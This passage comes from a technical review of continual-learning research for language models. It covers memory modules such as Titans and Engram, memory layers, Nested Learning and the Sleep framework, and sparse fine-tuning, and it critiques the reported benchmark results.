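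They also used BABILong, a harder test in which a model has to reason over facts scattered through a very long document. A small MAC model fine-tuned for the test beat every other system, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 70 times as many weights and used a search tool to find relevant passages. GPT-4 was not fine-tuned for the test, so this comparison favours Titans. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, reports that the fine-tuned MAC model was over 90% accurate with a million tokens of text. In a second comparison, with large pretrained models given only a few examples, MAC again came first.

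These results come from small models, the largest of which had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text used for Llama 3. At that size, MAC averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a Transformer and 51.4% for the best competing hybrid. Models with deeper memory modules predicted text better but trained more slowly.

A memory that changes with each conversation also gives every user different weights, which is expensive. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that companies can then no longer run many users' requests through the same weights at once, unless engineers find a workaround.

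### Memory layers

The lookup table avoids that overhead because all users share it. Its modern form dates from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) expanded it to 128 billion weights, about a hundred times the size of earlier memory layers.

A memory layer resembles attention, except that its keys and values are trained weights and do not come from the current text. For a query q, the layer finds the set I of the few entries whose keys match best, and returns a weighted average of their values:

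y = softmax(K_I q) · V_I

Comparing each query with millions of keys would be far too slow. Product keys avoid this by building every key from two halves. A table of about a million entries needs only two lists of 1,024 half-keys each, because each pairing of a first half with a second half identifies one entry. The layer splits the query in two, scores each half against its own list, and adds the scores. The best entries must combine high-scoring halves, so the layer checks only a few pairings. The search takes about a thousandth of the arithmetic of a full search.

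Berges and colleagues replaced up to three of a model's MLPs with memory layers that share one table. Replacing more made the model worse, which suggests that it needs both MLPs and memory layers. The next table shows how a model with 1.3 billion ordinary weights did on two sets of factual questions as its memory table grew.

| Entries in the table | Total weights | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
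|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 billion | 32.6 | 7.8 |
| 1 million | 3.4 billion | 42.9 | 13.7 |
| 4 million | 9.8 billion | 51.2 | 14.4 |
| 16 million | 35.6 billion | 58.7 | 20.1 |
| 64 million | 138.7 billion | 62.1 | 20.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, no table | 7 billion | 64.0 | 25.1 |

With the largest table, the small model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA using a tenth of the training computation, but it needed about twenty times as many weights. A memory layer therefore saves computation but requires much more storage.

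The benefit was smaller in a larger model. Berges and colleagues added a memory table of 64 billion weights to a model with 8 billion ordinary ones. After 200 billion tokens of training, the table raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 8.8 points. After a trillion tokens, the gain was 3.4 points, and the model with the table did slightly worse on one of the two coding tests. The table seems to help a model learn facts sooner, but part of that lead disappears with longer training.

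The models in these experiments do not learn after training. Berges and colleagues only express a hope that the design could help with continual learning, because each input uses so few entries that changing them might not affect the rest of the model's knowledge. Later work on sparse memory fine-tuning built on this idea. The overwriting in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* happened in a similar table, but one whose entries change while the model reads.

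### DeepSeek's Engram and its successors

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed a simpler kind of table with researchers at Peking University. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) observed that a Transformer uses several layers to work out common phrases. In one published example, a model needed six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". Their module, Engram, looks such phrases up in the table instead.

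At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens in a table of vectors, using a fixed formula called a hash to turn each phrase into a row number. Two phrases can get the same row number, so Engram uses eight hashes for each phrase length and joins the vectors it retrieves into one. It then compares this vector with the model's current internal state to compute a gate between 0 and 1, which shrinks the vector when it doesn't suit the context.

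The main experiment compared two models with the same number of weights and the same computation per token, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both were mixtures of experts, models that contain many alternative MLPs and run only a few for each token. The Engram model had 55 experts instead of 72, with a table of 5.7 billion weights replacing the other 17.

The table helped less on factual questions, where one might expect it to help most, than on reasoning. Scores rose from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the score rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to phrase lookup freeing the early layers for other work. They found that the Engram model's fifth layer most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. Attention also seemed to have more capacity for distant text, since accuracy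 at finding several planted items in 32,000 tokens rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

Cheng and colleagues tested what the table holds by switching it off in the trained model. The model kept 29% of its original score on TriviaQA and 93% on C3, a reading test that supplies the relevant passage. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

That conclusion needs care because a model can depend on an Engram module without using it to look up content. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026), switching off the module ruined an image generator's pictures, raising a standard error measure from 4.89 to 115. But filling the memory with examples of the right kind of object worked no better than filling it with examples of the wrong kind. A collapse after switching off a component therefore shows only that the model relied on it. The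 contrast between facts and reading comprehension in Cheng and colleagues' test is stronger evidence, because a general breakdown would have damaged both.

Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from cheap ordinary memory before the model needs them. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion weights this way and slowed the model by less than 3%.

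Within months, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) described a much larger model with a similar table in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. The model has 125 billion weights and another 51 billion in phrase tables. Larger tables kept lowering the loss, but accuracy on other tests stopped improving. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) reports that one model can use a table trained with another. A version that looked up single tokens instead of phrases brought no benefit, even though it also added weights.

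*EngramEdit* (2026) comes closest to making such a table learn after training. To update a fact, it computes a correction vector for each phrase involved and stores it separately under that exact phrase, leaving the original table unchanged. The model adds the correction whenever the phrase appears. Because each phrase has its own correction, updating one does not affect another that shares its row in the original table. Someone still has to choose the fact and run the update, so this method edits a model's knowledge but does not let the model learn from its own experience.

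### Do self-updating memories memorize?

The case for modules such as Titans depends on the assumption that the inner loop stores associations the model later retrieves. Two groups have tested this assumption in different ways.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt Titans from its description because Google had released no code. They had to guess several details the description left out, including whether the model predicts from all segments or only the last, and how many attention layers and heads it has.

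Di Nepi and colleagues got mixed results from their small version. In a film recommendation task, adding the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established model without it scored 0.45. In a task of filling in missing words, the memory raised accuracy from 5.2% to 5.5%, while a standard model reached 5.6%. These scores are so low that none of the models can be said to have learned the language task well. The researchers say the models with memory fell short because cutting texts into short segments hurt performance more than the memory helped.

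They also tested whether the memory could keep learning by itself, by freezing the rest of the model and continuing to update the memory on its binding loss. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly declined after that. One explanation they offer is that the frozen layers still compute keys and values suited to the memory as it was before the updates. The texts had at most 512 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about long documents, but it is directly relevant to continual learning, which needs updates that accumulate.

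*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, deeper test on two designs that use key-value binding. LaCT handles language and generates new views of a photographed scene, and ViTTT classifies images. If these designs work by storing and retrieving values, reversing the inner gradient should ruin them, because every step would make the memory worse at returning the right value. Replacing the queries with keys should also badly hurt performance, since the queries specify what to retrieve. Liu and colleagues tried both changes, retraining the models with reversed gradients from scratch.

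| Version | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality (higher is better) | Image classification: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Inner gradient reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change made much difference. In another experiment, taking more inner-loop steps during use improved the fit between keys and values but made the results worse.

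Their Theorem 5.1 explains why. Write the inner network as f(x) = φ(x)W, where W is its last layer and φ is everything before it. One gradient step on the key k changes the last layer to

W′ = W + φ(k)ᵀg, where g = −η ∂L/∂f(k)

and the output for a query q is then

φ′(q)W′ = φ′(q)(W + φ(k)ᵀg)

where φ′ is φ after the same step. Linear attention has this form too. It adds the product of a key and a value to a matrix, and then multiplies the matrix by a query. Here φ(k) acts as the key, g as the value and φ′(q) as the query. Two further theorems extend the result to a whole sequence of tokens and to momentum, which turns out only to rescale the value that each token contributes.

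In LaCT and ViTTT, the inner loss is the negative dot product of f(k) and v, so g is ηv. Reversing the gradient stores −v, and the outer loop can compensate by learning values with the opposite sign. Replacing queries with keys is harmless because φ changes between writing and reading, so it can still map the same vector differently in each step.

If the inner loop is a form of linear attention, many of its refinements may be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues removed them from LaCT one after another. Updating only the last layer improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93, the best result. Reducing the design to plain linear attention gave 16.80, only 0.37 worse than the original, and made the layer about 29 times faster. Removing momentum helped slightly, whereas removing it from Titans had raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0. A refinement that helps one design can thus be useless in another,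 so it is risky to add up the gains from separate papers.

The result is compatible with these layers having memory, since linear attention itself stores associations, and the Qwen Team describe it that way. Three-quarters of the attention layers in the Qwen Team's new model use Gated DeltaNet, whose update is close to the Titans rule with a single matrix and no momentum. Liu and colleagues undermine the idea that the inner loop works better the more faithfully it memorizes. However, they judged their language models only by perplexity on books. Cai and colleagues found that models with almost identical losses can differ in retrieval, so a needle-in-a-haystack test might have shown harm from the missing queries.

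The findings apply only partly to Titans. It meets the conditions of the theorems, but Liu and colleagues did not test it because no implementation was available. Titans also uses a squared-error loss, so g contains the difference between v and what the memory already returns, and reversing the gradient does more than flip a sign. Suppose the outer loop has learned to supply −2 where the memory should return 2. Repeated reversed steps would bring recall to 1, 2.5 and 4.75, growing without limit, while normal steps towards 2 would give 1, 1.5 and 1.75. LaCT kept working after the reversal, but Titans might not, although decay might limit the growth. The theorems do not cover TTT-E2E or other end-to-end methods, because their inner loop has no binding loss.

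Titans' high retrieval scores remain hard to reconcile with results for related designs. TTT-E2E retrieved almost no pass keys from outside its attention window, and the best fixed-size-memory model that Cai and colleagues tested averaged under 28% on the full RULER set. Part of the difference comes from the tests, because Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans on only the single-needle tasks in RULER, and the full set includes much harder ones.

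The update rules may also matter. Titans sets the strength of each write token by token, so it can write a planted number strongly and the filler around it hardly at all. TTT-E2E averages its loss over about 1,000 tokens before each step, so a ten-token needle makes up about 1% of that average. But the 2024 layer uses the same binding loss as Titans and still retrieved almost no words or numbers at 16,000 tokens, and its lack of momentum and decay explains only part of that failure. Training details omitted from the description of Titans could explain the rest. Di Nepi and colleagues had to fill in those details themselves, and they did not run a needle test.

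## Nested learning and sleep-like consolidation

A Titans memory does not pass what it learns from a text into the model's slower weights. Researchers led by Ali Behrouz at Google have tried to address this in two ways. Nested Learning gives a model parts that change at intermediate speeds. The Sleep framework adds a phase in which the model stops reading and moves recent learning into slower weights, a process that neuroscientists and AI researchers call consolidation.

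### Learning at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. The paper treats a model as a set of learning problems, often one inside another. Each problem has its own data, objective and update frequency, which is the number of times that part of the model changes per data point processed, such as a token.

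An ordinary Transformer has only the two extremes of update frequency. Attention takes every new token into account immediately, so Behrouz and colleagues count it as a memory with an infinite update frequency, although it takes no gradient steps. The MLPs don't change after training, so their update frequency is zero.

The same description covers training. Many training algorithms use momentum, a running total of recent gradients, so they have a fast memory (the momentum) that feeds a slow one (the weights). Developers normally discard the momentum when training ends, and Behrouz and colleagues warn that this can make it harder for the model to learn new things later. They regard pretraining as in-context learning with all the training data as the context. On this view, test-time training is also in-context learning, because what the model learned is lost once the text is gone. Training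 then differs from use only in that developers let information flow from the fast parts into the slow ones.

### The continuum memory system

The continuum memory system replaces the single MLP in a Transformer block with a chain of MLPs, each of which passes its output to the next. Every MLP has a chunk size C, the number of tokens between its updates. After token i, its weights θ become

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − (sum of ηₜ∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ) over the last C tokens), if i is a multiple of C

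θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ, otherwise

where η is the learning rate and ℓ is the model's ordinary objective, which for a language model is the next-token loss. The following table shows what happens to three MLPs with chunk sizes of 1, 4 and 16 over a text of 16 tokens.

| After token | Chunk size 1 | Chunk size 4 | Chunk size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Changes each time | No change | No change |
| 4 | Changes | Changes, using tokens 1–4 | No change |
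| 5 to 15 | Changes each time | Changes after tokens 8 and 12 | No change |
| 16 | Changes | Changes, using tokens 13–16 | Changes, using tokens 1–16 |

Suppose the first eight tokens are about a client's tax return and the next eight are about a holiday. By token 12, the fastest MLP has updated four times on the holiday tokens and may have overwritten what it stored about the tax return. The middle one has updated twice on the tax tokens and once on the holiday tokens. The slowest hasn't updated yet, so it keeps older knowledge that the other two may have lost.

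Adding up gradients also filters out brief fluctuations. If a weight's gradients over four tokens are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the weight moves back and forth in the fastest MLP and stays the same in the middle one. The drawback is that a fact mentioned only at token 3 contributes one of the sixteen terms in the slowest MLP's update, so it may leave little trace there.

Behrouz and colleagues suggest that lost knowledge can also return to a fast MLP, because training sets the starting weights of all the MLPs together. This protection is weaker when the MLPs update at the same time, as all three do after token 16. Behrouz's group acknowledges in a later paper that forgetting can happen then.

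How long the learning lasts depends on how the MLPs are connected. In a fully nested version, a fast MLP resets to its learned starting weights whenever its context ends, much as a test-time training layer does. Another version trains all the starting weights together at the slowest level, and a third runs the MLPs side by side and combines their outputs.

### Hope and the Llama 3 variant

The Hope model combines this system with a self-modifying form of Titans. Titans uses fixed matrices to produce keys, values, the learning rate and decay. Hope replaces these matrices with small networks that change as the model reads. Each network also generates the target values for its own updates. Only the matrix that produces queries stays fixed. The Titans part has a more elaborate learning rule than the chain of MLPs but much less capacity.

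A variant called Hope-Attention uses full attention in place of the Titans part, so an existing Transformer can be converted to it. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, assigned their trained MLPs to different update speeds, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. If the inner learning rates were set to zero, the converted MLPs would keep their trained weights, so a developer can use these rates to control how far the model departs from those weights.

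The continual-learning results come from these converted Llama models, which still use full attention. Behrouz and colleagues trained the attention-free Hope, a much smaller model, from scratch, mainly for tests of language and long texts.

### Learning new categories and languages

In class-incremental learning, new categories arrive over time and the model must still recognise the earlier ones. Behrouz and colleagues tested this with 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of question from bank customers, and 70 topics of Wikipedia articles. They compared the converted models with Llama models that had the same extra training but learned only from examples in the context window. They also compared them with Elastic Weight Consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and InCA, which adds an external learner to in-context learning. Hope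 was the most accurate on all three data sets, though the paper plots the scores and states only the ranking in its text. Sorting short texts into labelled categories is a far narrower skill than getting better at a job.

The second experiment is closer to how people learn. The model had to learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, and translate from both into English. With only one language to learn, every version of Hope roughly matched or beat in-context learning. When the two languages came in sequence, in-context learning fell almost to the model's performance from pretraining alone. Hope improved with each added memory level, and the version with three extra levels nearly matched in-context learning's scores on one language at a time. This is the best evidence in the paper that several speeds are better than one, though the sequence had only two languages.

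Adding levels also helped on long documents, including a set of 200 questions about fictional patients' medical records. Every version of Hope beat in-context learning there. Behrouz and colleagues left out a comparison with Cartridges, a method that trains a compact cache for each document. Their stated reasons were that Hope uses more memory and that the two methods need very different amounts of computation.

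### Long texts, and where full attention still wins

For the retrieval tests, Behrouz and colleagues trained all the models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for texts of 16,000 tokens.

| What the model must find | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass key | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
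| A long random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| One item among many similar ones | 61.4 | 60.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Answers to several queries | 29.8 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Several values for one key | 21.5 | 24.8 | 8.2 | 11.4 |

Hope matched or beat Titans on every test, but both scored far below full attention on everything except pass keys. The Titans memory can retrieve one simple needle but mostly fails to distinguish between many similar items.

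Adding the continuum memory system to a Transformer made little difference to retrieval. Hope-Attention scored an average of 4 points more than the plain Transformer across the six tests, but four-fifths of that gain came from the pass-key test. The average gain on the other five tests was about one point.

On six further tests of recalling information from a text, the Transformer beat Hope every time. The gap was only 1.4 points on textbook questions but 25 points on a set of documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, where the Transformer scored 67.3% and Hope 41.9%. Hope still came first among the models without full attention.

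With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training, Hope averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a Transformer. It also scored 100% on tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, such as whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The Transformer failed several of these tasks completely, while the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, solved them all.

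On BABILong, which tests reasoning over scattered facts, a fine-tuned Hope kept its accuracy up to 10 million tokens, whereas Titans' accuracy fell quickly after one million. Large models such as GPT-4, which were not fine-tuned, failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Behrouz and colleagues note that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning.

Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, was more optimistic than these results justify. In it, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) said the aim was to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper itself concludes that forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more.

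### A new method or a new description?

Much of Nested Learning describes known methods in new terms. The link between linear attention and gradient steps predates it. Training a model's starting weights so that it adapts quickly is a well-known technique from 2017, and networks that modify their own weights go back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. Behrouz and colleagues cite all of this work. A 2022 version of Schmidhuber's self-modifying network also got perfect scores on the state-tracking tasks, though unlike Hope it can't process a text in parallel during training.

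The update rule of the continuum memory system is also close to that of TTT-E2E, which already has MLPs at two speeds, some changing and some fixed. The continuum memory system adds MLPs that update at a range of speeds in between.

A new description can still be useful if it leads to better designs. Behrouz and colleagues used Nested Learning to design M3, a training algorithm that keeps one fast and one slow running total of gradients. On image classifiers with 24 and 86 million weights, M3 reached a lower loss than the standard algorithms AdamW and Muon but ran more slowly than Muon. Other groups had devised algorithms with several running totals without using Nested Learning, so M3 is weak evidence that the theory was needed.

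Tests that remove one part of Hope at a time also gave mixed results. Removing the continuum memory system lowered average accuracy on common-sense tests from 58.1% to 57.3%. Keeping the network that produces values fixed had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 55.1%. However, these tests measure ordinary language ability, and a part that adds little there may matter more when a model learns two languages in sequence.

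Hope therefore looks like another step in an existing line of work. It keeps the Titans memory, makes more of it adjustable, and adds memories behind it that update more slowly. Most of its gains over Titans on language tests and retrieval are a few points, which fits gradual progress. The main sign of a larger gain is the translation result, which involves an ability closer to continual learning.

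### How the Sleep framework works

In the continuum memory system, new knowledge still has to share a fixed number of weights with everything the model learned before. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Models Need Sleep* that this design only postpones forgetting. Their model alternates between a waking phase, in which it reads new material, and a sleep phase, in which it takes in little or no outside input and trains on text it generates itself.

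Other researchers had similar ideas at about the same time. Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep* notes that "Do Language Models Need Sleep?", a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland, came out a week before the Google paper did in June 2026. A version of the Google paper had been public since September 2025.

Sleep begins when one of the faster MLPs is due for an update, which might overwrite what it has learned. Each MLP in this design is a mixture of experts, and the model proceeds in three steps:

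1. It calculates the update to the fast MLP but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small new expert in the next slower MLP, and trains only that expert until the updated model behaves like the model before the update.
3. It applies the update, clears the small experts that the fast MLP collected during earlier sleeps, and keeps the new one.

The new expert has to store whatever the fast MLP is about to lose. The older experts in the slower MLP don't change during this training, so the new knowledge can't overwrite theirs. If the fast MLP updates every 1,000 tokens and the slower one every 10,000, the slower one receives ten such transfers before its own update. A developer can build the spare experts into the model from the start and keep them switched off until they are needed.

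Behrouz and colleagues call the training in step 2 knowledge seeding. Distillation ordinarily trains a small model to imitate a large one, but here the teacher is the smaller model, without the new expert, and the student is the larger model that includes it. The student writes text, and the teacher's probabilities for each token show where the two differ. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained this way had the teacher's knowledge but used it poorly, so they added reinforcement learning, in which the student completes passages written by the teacher and earns a reward for matching their meaning and wording.

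The second half of sleep is dreaming, in which the model writes its own training material. Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method that rewards a model for writing material that improves its performance. Given a passage to learn, the model writes several "dreams" about it, with a randomly chosen expert mixed in to encourage unusual connections. The system keeps the dreams that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. It rewards a dream if the copy trained on it does better on the task.

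Behrouz and colleagues say dreaming needs no human supervision, but it needs a score for each task. An AI video editor learning one client's taste would have no score unless someone provided it.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses the word "dreaming" differently, for a way of organising an agent's memory and correcting mistakes in it. A method called sleep-time compute similarly summarises past conversations as text, whereas the Google framework changes the model's weights.

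### What the Sleep experiments found

The table compares Sleep with the original model and with the best rival method in each test. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, SQuAD consists of questions about passages the model has studied but can no longer see, and ARC is a set of abstract puzzles.

| Test | Model | Original model | Best rival | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B | 49.8% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
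| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B | 34.5% | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B | 25.7% | 28.1% | 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 68.1% | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| SQuAD, one passage | Same as in SEAL's tests | 31.9% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| SQuAD, 200 passages | Same as in SEAL's tests | 31.9% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| ARC, 8 selected puzzles | Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 72.5% | 80% |

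In mathematics, the best competing method was usually on-policy self-distillation, in which a model that has seen a worked solution teaches a copy of itself that hasn't. Sleep led by at most 2.6 points, which is less than one extra problem solved on average, since each year's AIME has 30 problems. Activating new experts, the central idea of the framework, accounted for about one point in the 8-billion-weight model. The experiments didn't test whether the model forgot anything while it improved at mathematics.

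SEAL was the best rival on SQuAD and ARC. The ARC test used only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, and Sleep got 32 of the 40 attempts right, compared with 29 for SEAL. On SQuAD, most of the gain over the original model came from dreaming. Without it, accuracy with one passage dropped from 48.9% to 35.7%. Dreaming is also the part of Sleep most similar to SEAL, so Sleep's own contribution here is two or three points. The model studied the 200 passages in a single training run, so this test measures how well it absorbs facts and provides little evidence of how well it learns them one after another.

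The continual-learning tests from *Nested Learning* are more relevant. Behrouz and colleagues report that Hope with sleep was more accurate than the original Hope, in-context learning and the other baselines on the class-incremental tests, which again used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. When the model studied Manchu and Kalamang in sequence, Hope with three sleep stages nearly matched its scores from studying each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning and Cartridges did worse than in-context learning on at least one language.

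Hope achieved some of these results before sleep was added. The original version came close to single-language performance with three extra memory levels, and it handled 10 million tokens on BABILong. *Nested Learning* credits the BABILong result mainly to the continuum memory system, while Behrouz and colleagues credit a nearly identical result to sleep. Only the class-incremental test directly compares Hope with and without sleep, so it is the best evidence that sleep helps.

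In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method as a way for models to keep absorbing new facts while "mitigating catastrophic forgetting". The Chinese technology news site IT之家 covered the announcement in *告别知识截止日* (2026) and reported that performance barely dropped as the model learned new languages in several stages. That test used two languages in the June paper. An assistant that learned on the job would go through many sleeps, and its slowest MLP would accumulate experts because there is no slower MLP to pass them to.

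Sleep also takes about four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of training steps. But fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as Sleep to reach the same mathematics scores.

### Attempts to reproduce Hope

The developer smallhours19, who rebuilt Hope from the published equations, says in *HOPE* that Google has not released official code or weights for the model. The rebuilt version has 30.6 million weights, about a twenty-fifth as many as the smallest Hope in Google's language tests, and trains in about seven hours on one graphics card. The developer had to fill gaps in the description, as Di Nepi and colleagues did with Titans, and also added measures the paper doesn't mention to keep training stable.

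In 40 needle tests, the small model predicted planted text better than a control did, by 2.59 bits per byte after 1,000 bytes of text and by 2.10 after 6,600. smallhours19 trained it on texts of 2,048 bytes and describes its loss on texts of 8,000 bytes as flat, although the reported loss rises from 1.66 to 1.96 bits per byte. These results suggest that the published equations describe a memory that works. The reproduction includes no continual-learning test, so it can't confirm Google's results on new categories and languages.

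## Continual fine-tuning: writing experience into lasting weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new material. It works with ordinary Transformers, and developers already use it to adapt models to particular jobs. Continual fine-tuning repeats the process as new material arrives, which makes forgetting the main problem.

### Why further training damages old abilities

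Pretraining batches mix text on many subjects. If a gradient step on a legal document slightly harms the model's arithmetic, later batches that contain arithmetic help correct this. Fine-tuning on legal documents alone removes that correction, so the damage can build up.

Learning from very little material makes this worse. To learn one fact from one message, a model may need gradient steps on many near-copies of the same sentence, which all push the weights in the same direction.

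The traditional remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new material. It works, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that the amount of old data to replay grows as the model learns more. Developers would also need suitable examples from each of a modern model's several training stages. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need little or no old data.

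### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to make fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes a large weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. This restricts how the model can change, but the product BA can still alter every entry of W and so affect every text the model processes. Earlier work cited by Lin and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA forget less than fully fine-tuned models but also learn less.

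Sparse memory fine-tuning updates only weights that other material rarely uses. It relies on memory layers, the large lookup tables from which a model reads a few entries per token. Lin and colleagues replaced the middle MLP of a model with 1.3 billion weights by a table of a million entries. For each batch of new text, their method counts how often the model reads each entry. It compares these counts with a record of the entries the model read in 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. The score of entry i is

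(reads of i ÷ all reads in this batch) × log(1,001 ÷ (1 + number of ordinary batches that read i))

This formula, called TF-IDF, comes from document search, where it picks out the words that distinguish one document from others. Suppose two entries each account for 0.5% of the reads. If 999 of the ordinary batches also read the first entry, it scores about 0.000005 and probably helps with something general such as grammar. If only four read the second entry, it scores 0.0265. For single facts, the method updates the 500 highest-scoring entries, which hold about half a million of the table's billion numbers, and freezes everything else.

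Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Full fine-tuning cut its score by 89%, LoRA by 71% and sparse fine-tuning by 11%, although the sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. In a second experiment, the model studied 1,824 Wikipedia passages, one at a time. All three methods reached similar accuracy on questions about the passages, and the sparse method again forgot the least. The sparse method used a different optimiser from the other two, but it still forgot less when all three used the same one.

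The choice of entries was essential, because the model forgot more when the method either updated every entry the model had read or chose entries by frequency alone. Some facts needed very few changes. For example, updating 25 entries was enough for the model to answer how long a swimmer's ban had lasted.

These experiments cover only factual questions, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool is already a natural solution for those. The model was also small, and its developers had to build in the memory layer before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes that requirement by adding memory layers to models that are already trained. It too reports minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning taught the model little and made it much worse at school mathematics.

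### Staying close to the model's own behaviour

Reinforcement learning can change all of a model's weights and still cause little forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers from an outside source. They taught Qwen2.5-3B mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which has the model write several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had left scores on six tests of earlier abilities almost unchanged, while SFT had lowered them substantially.

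The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the model before and after training, measured on the new task. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The result is zero if p and q are identical, and it grows when p gives high probability to outputs that are unlikely under q. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ.

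Shenfeld and colleagues studied the effect in a small image classifier. Its new task was to name any even digit when shown a handwritten even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so "8" is a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Suppose the classifier starts with the probabilities in the first row below. The other rows show three ways it could become fully accurate, with the KL divergence of each from the first row.

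| Behaviour on a picture of a 4 | "4" | "8" | Odd digits | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Keeps the old proportions | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Always "4" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Always "8" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.61 |

Reinforcement learning tends towards the second row. The classifier samples its own answers, so it gives "4" three times as often as "8", and the rewards strengthen both answers in that proportion. SFT trains the classifier to match the example labels, which could lead to the last row. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to whichever correct behaviour has the smallest KL divergence from the starting point.

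A language model has the same freedom on a much larger scale, because a math problem has many correct solutions that differ in wording, layout and order of steps. SFT pushes the model to copy all these features of the examples, including those that don't affect correctness. On-policy training, which uses the model's own outputs, mostly adjusts the probabilities of things the model already writes.

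The KL divergence KL(old‖new) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models. SFT caused little forgetting when its examples stayed close to the model's existing behaviour, and even less than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to minimise the divergence. Training a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, worked about as well as GRPO, so the source of the answers seems to matter more than learning from mistakes.

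The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor, explaining 34 to 58% of the variation in the classifier. This is compatible with the success of sparse memory fine-tuning, which selects entries by how rarely other text uses them. But the sparse results also suggest a limit to the KL rule. A model learning the length of a swimmer's ban must greatly change its answer to that question under any method, yet the three methods Lin and colleagues compared caused very different amounts of forgetting. The study did not measure KL divergence, but divergence on the new facts alone seems unlikely to explain such large differences.

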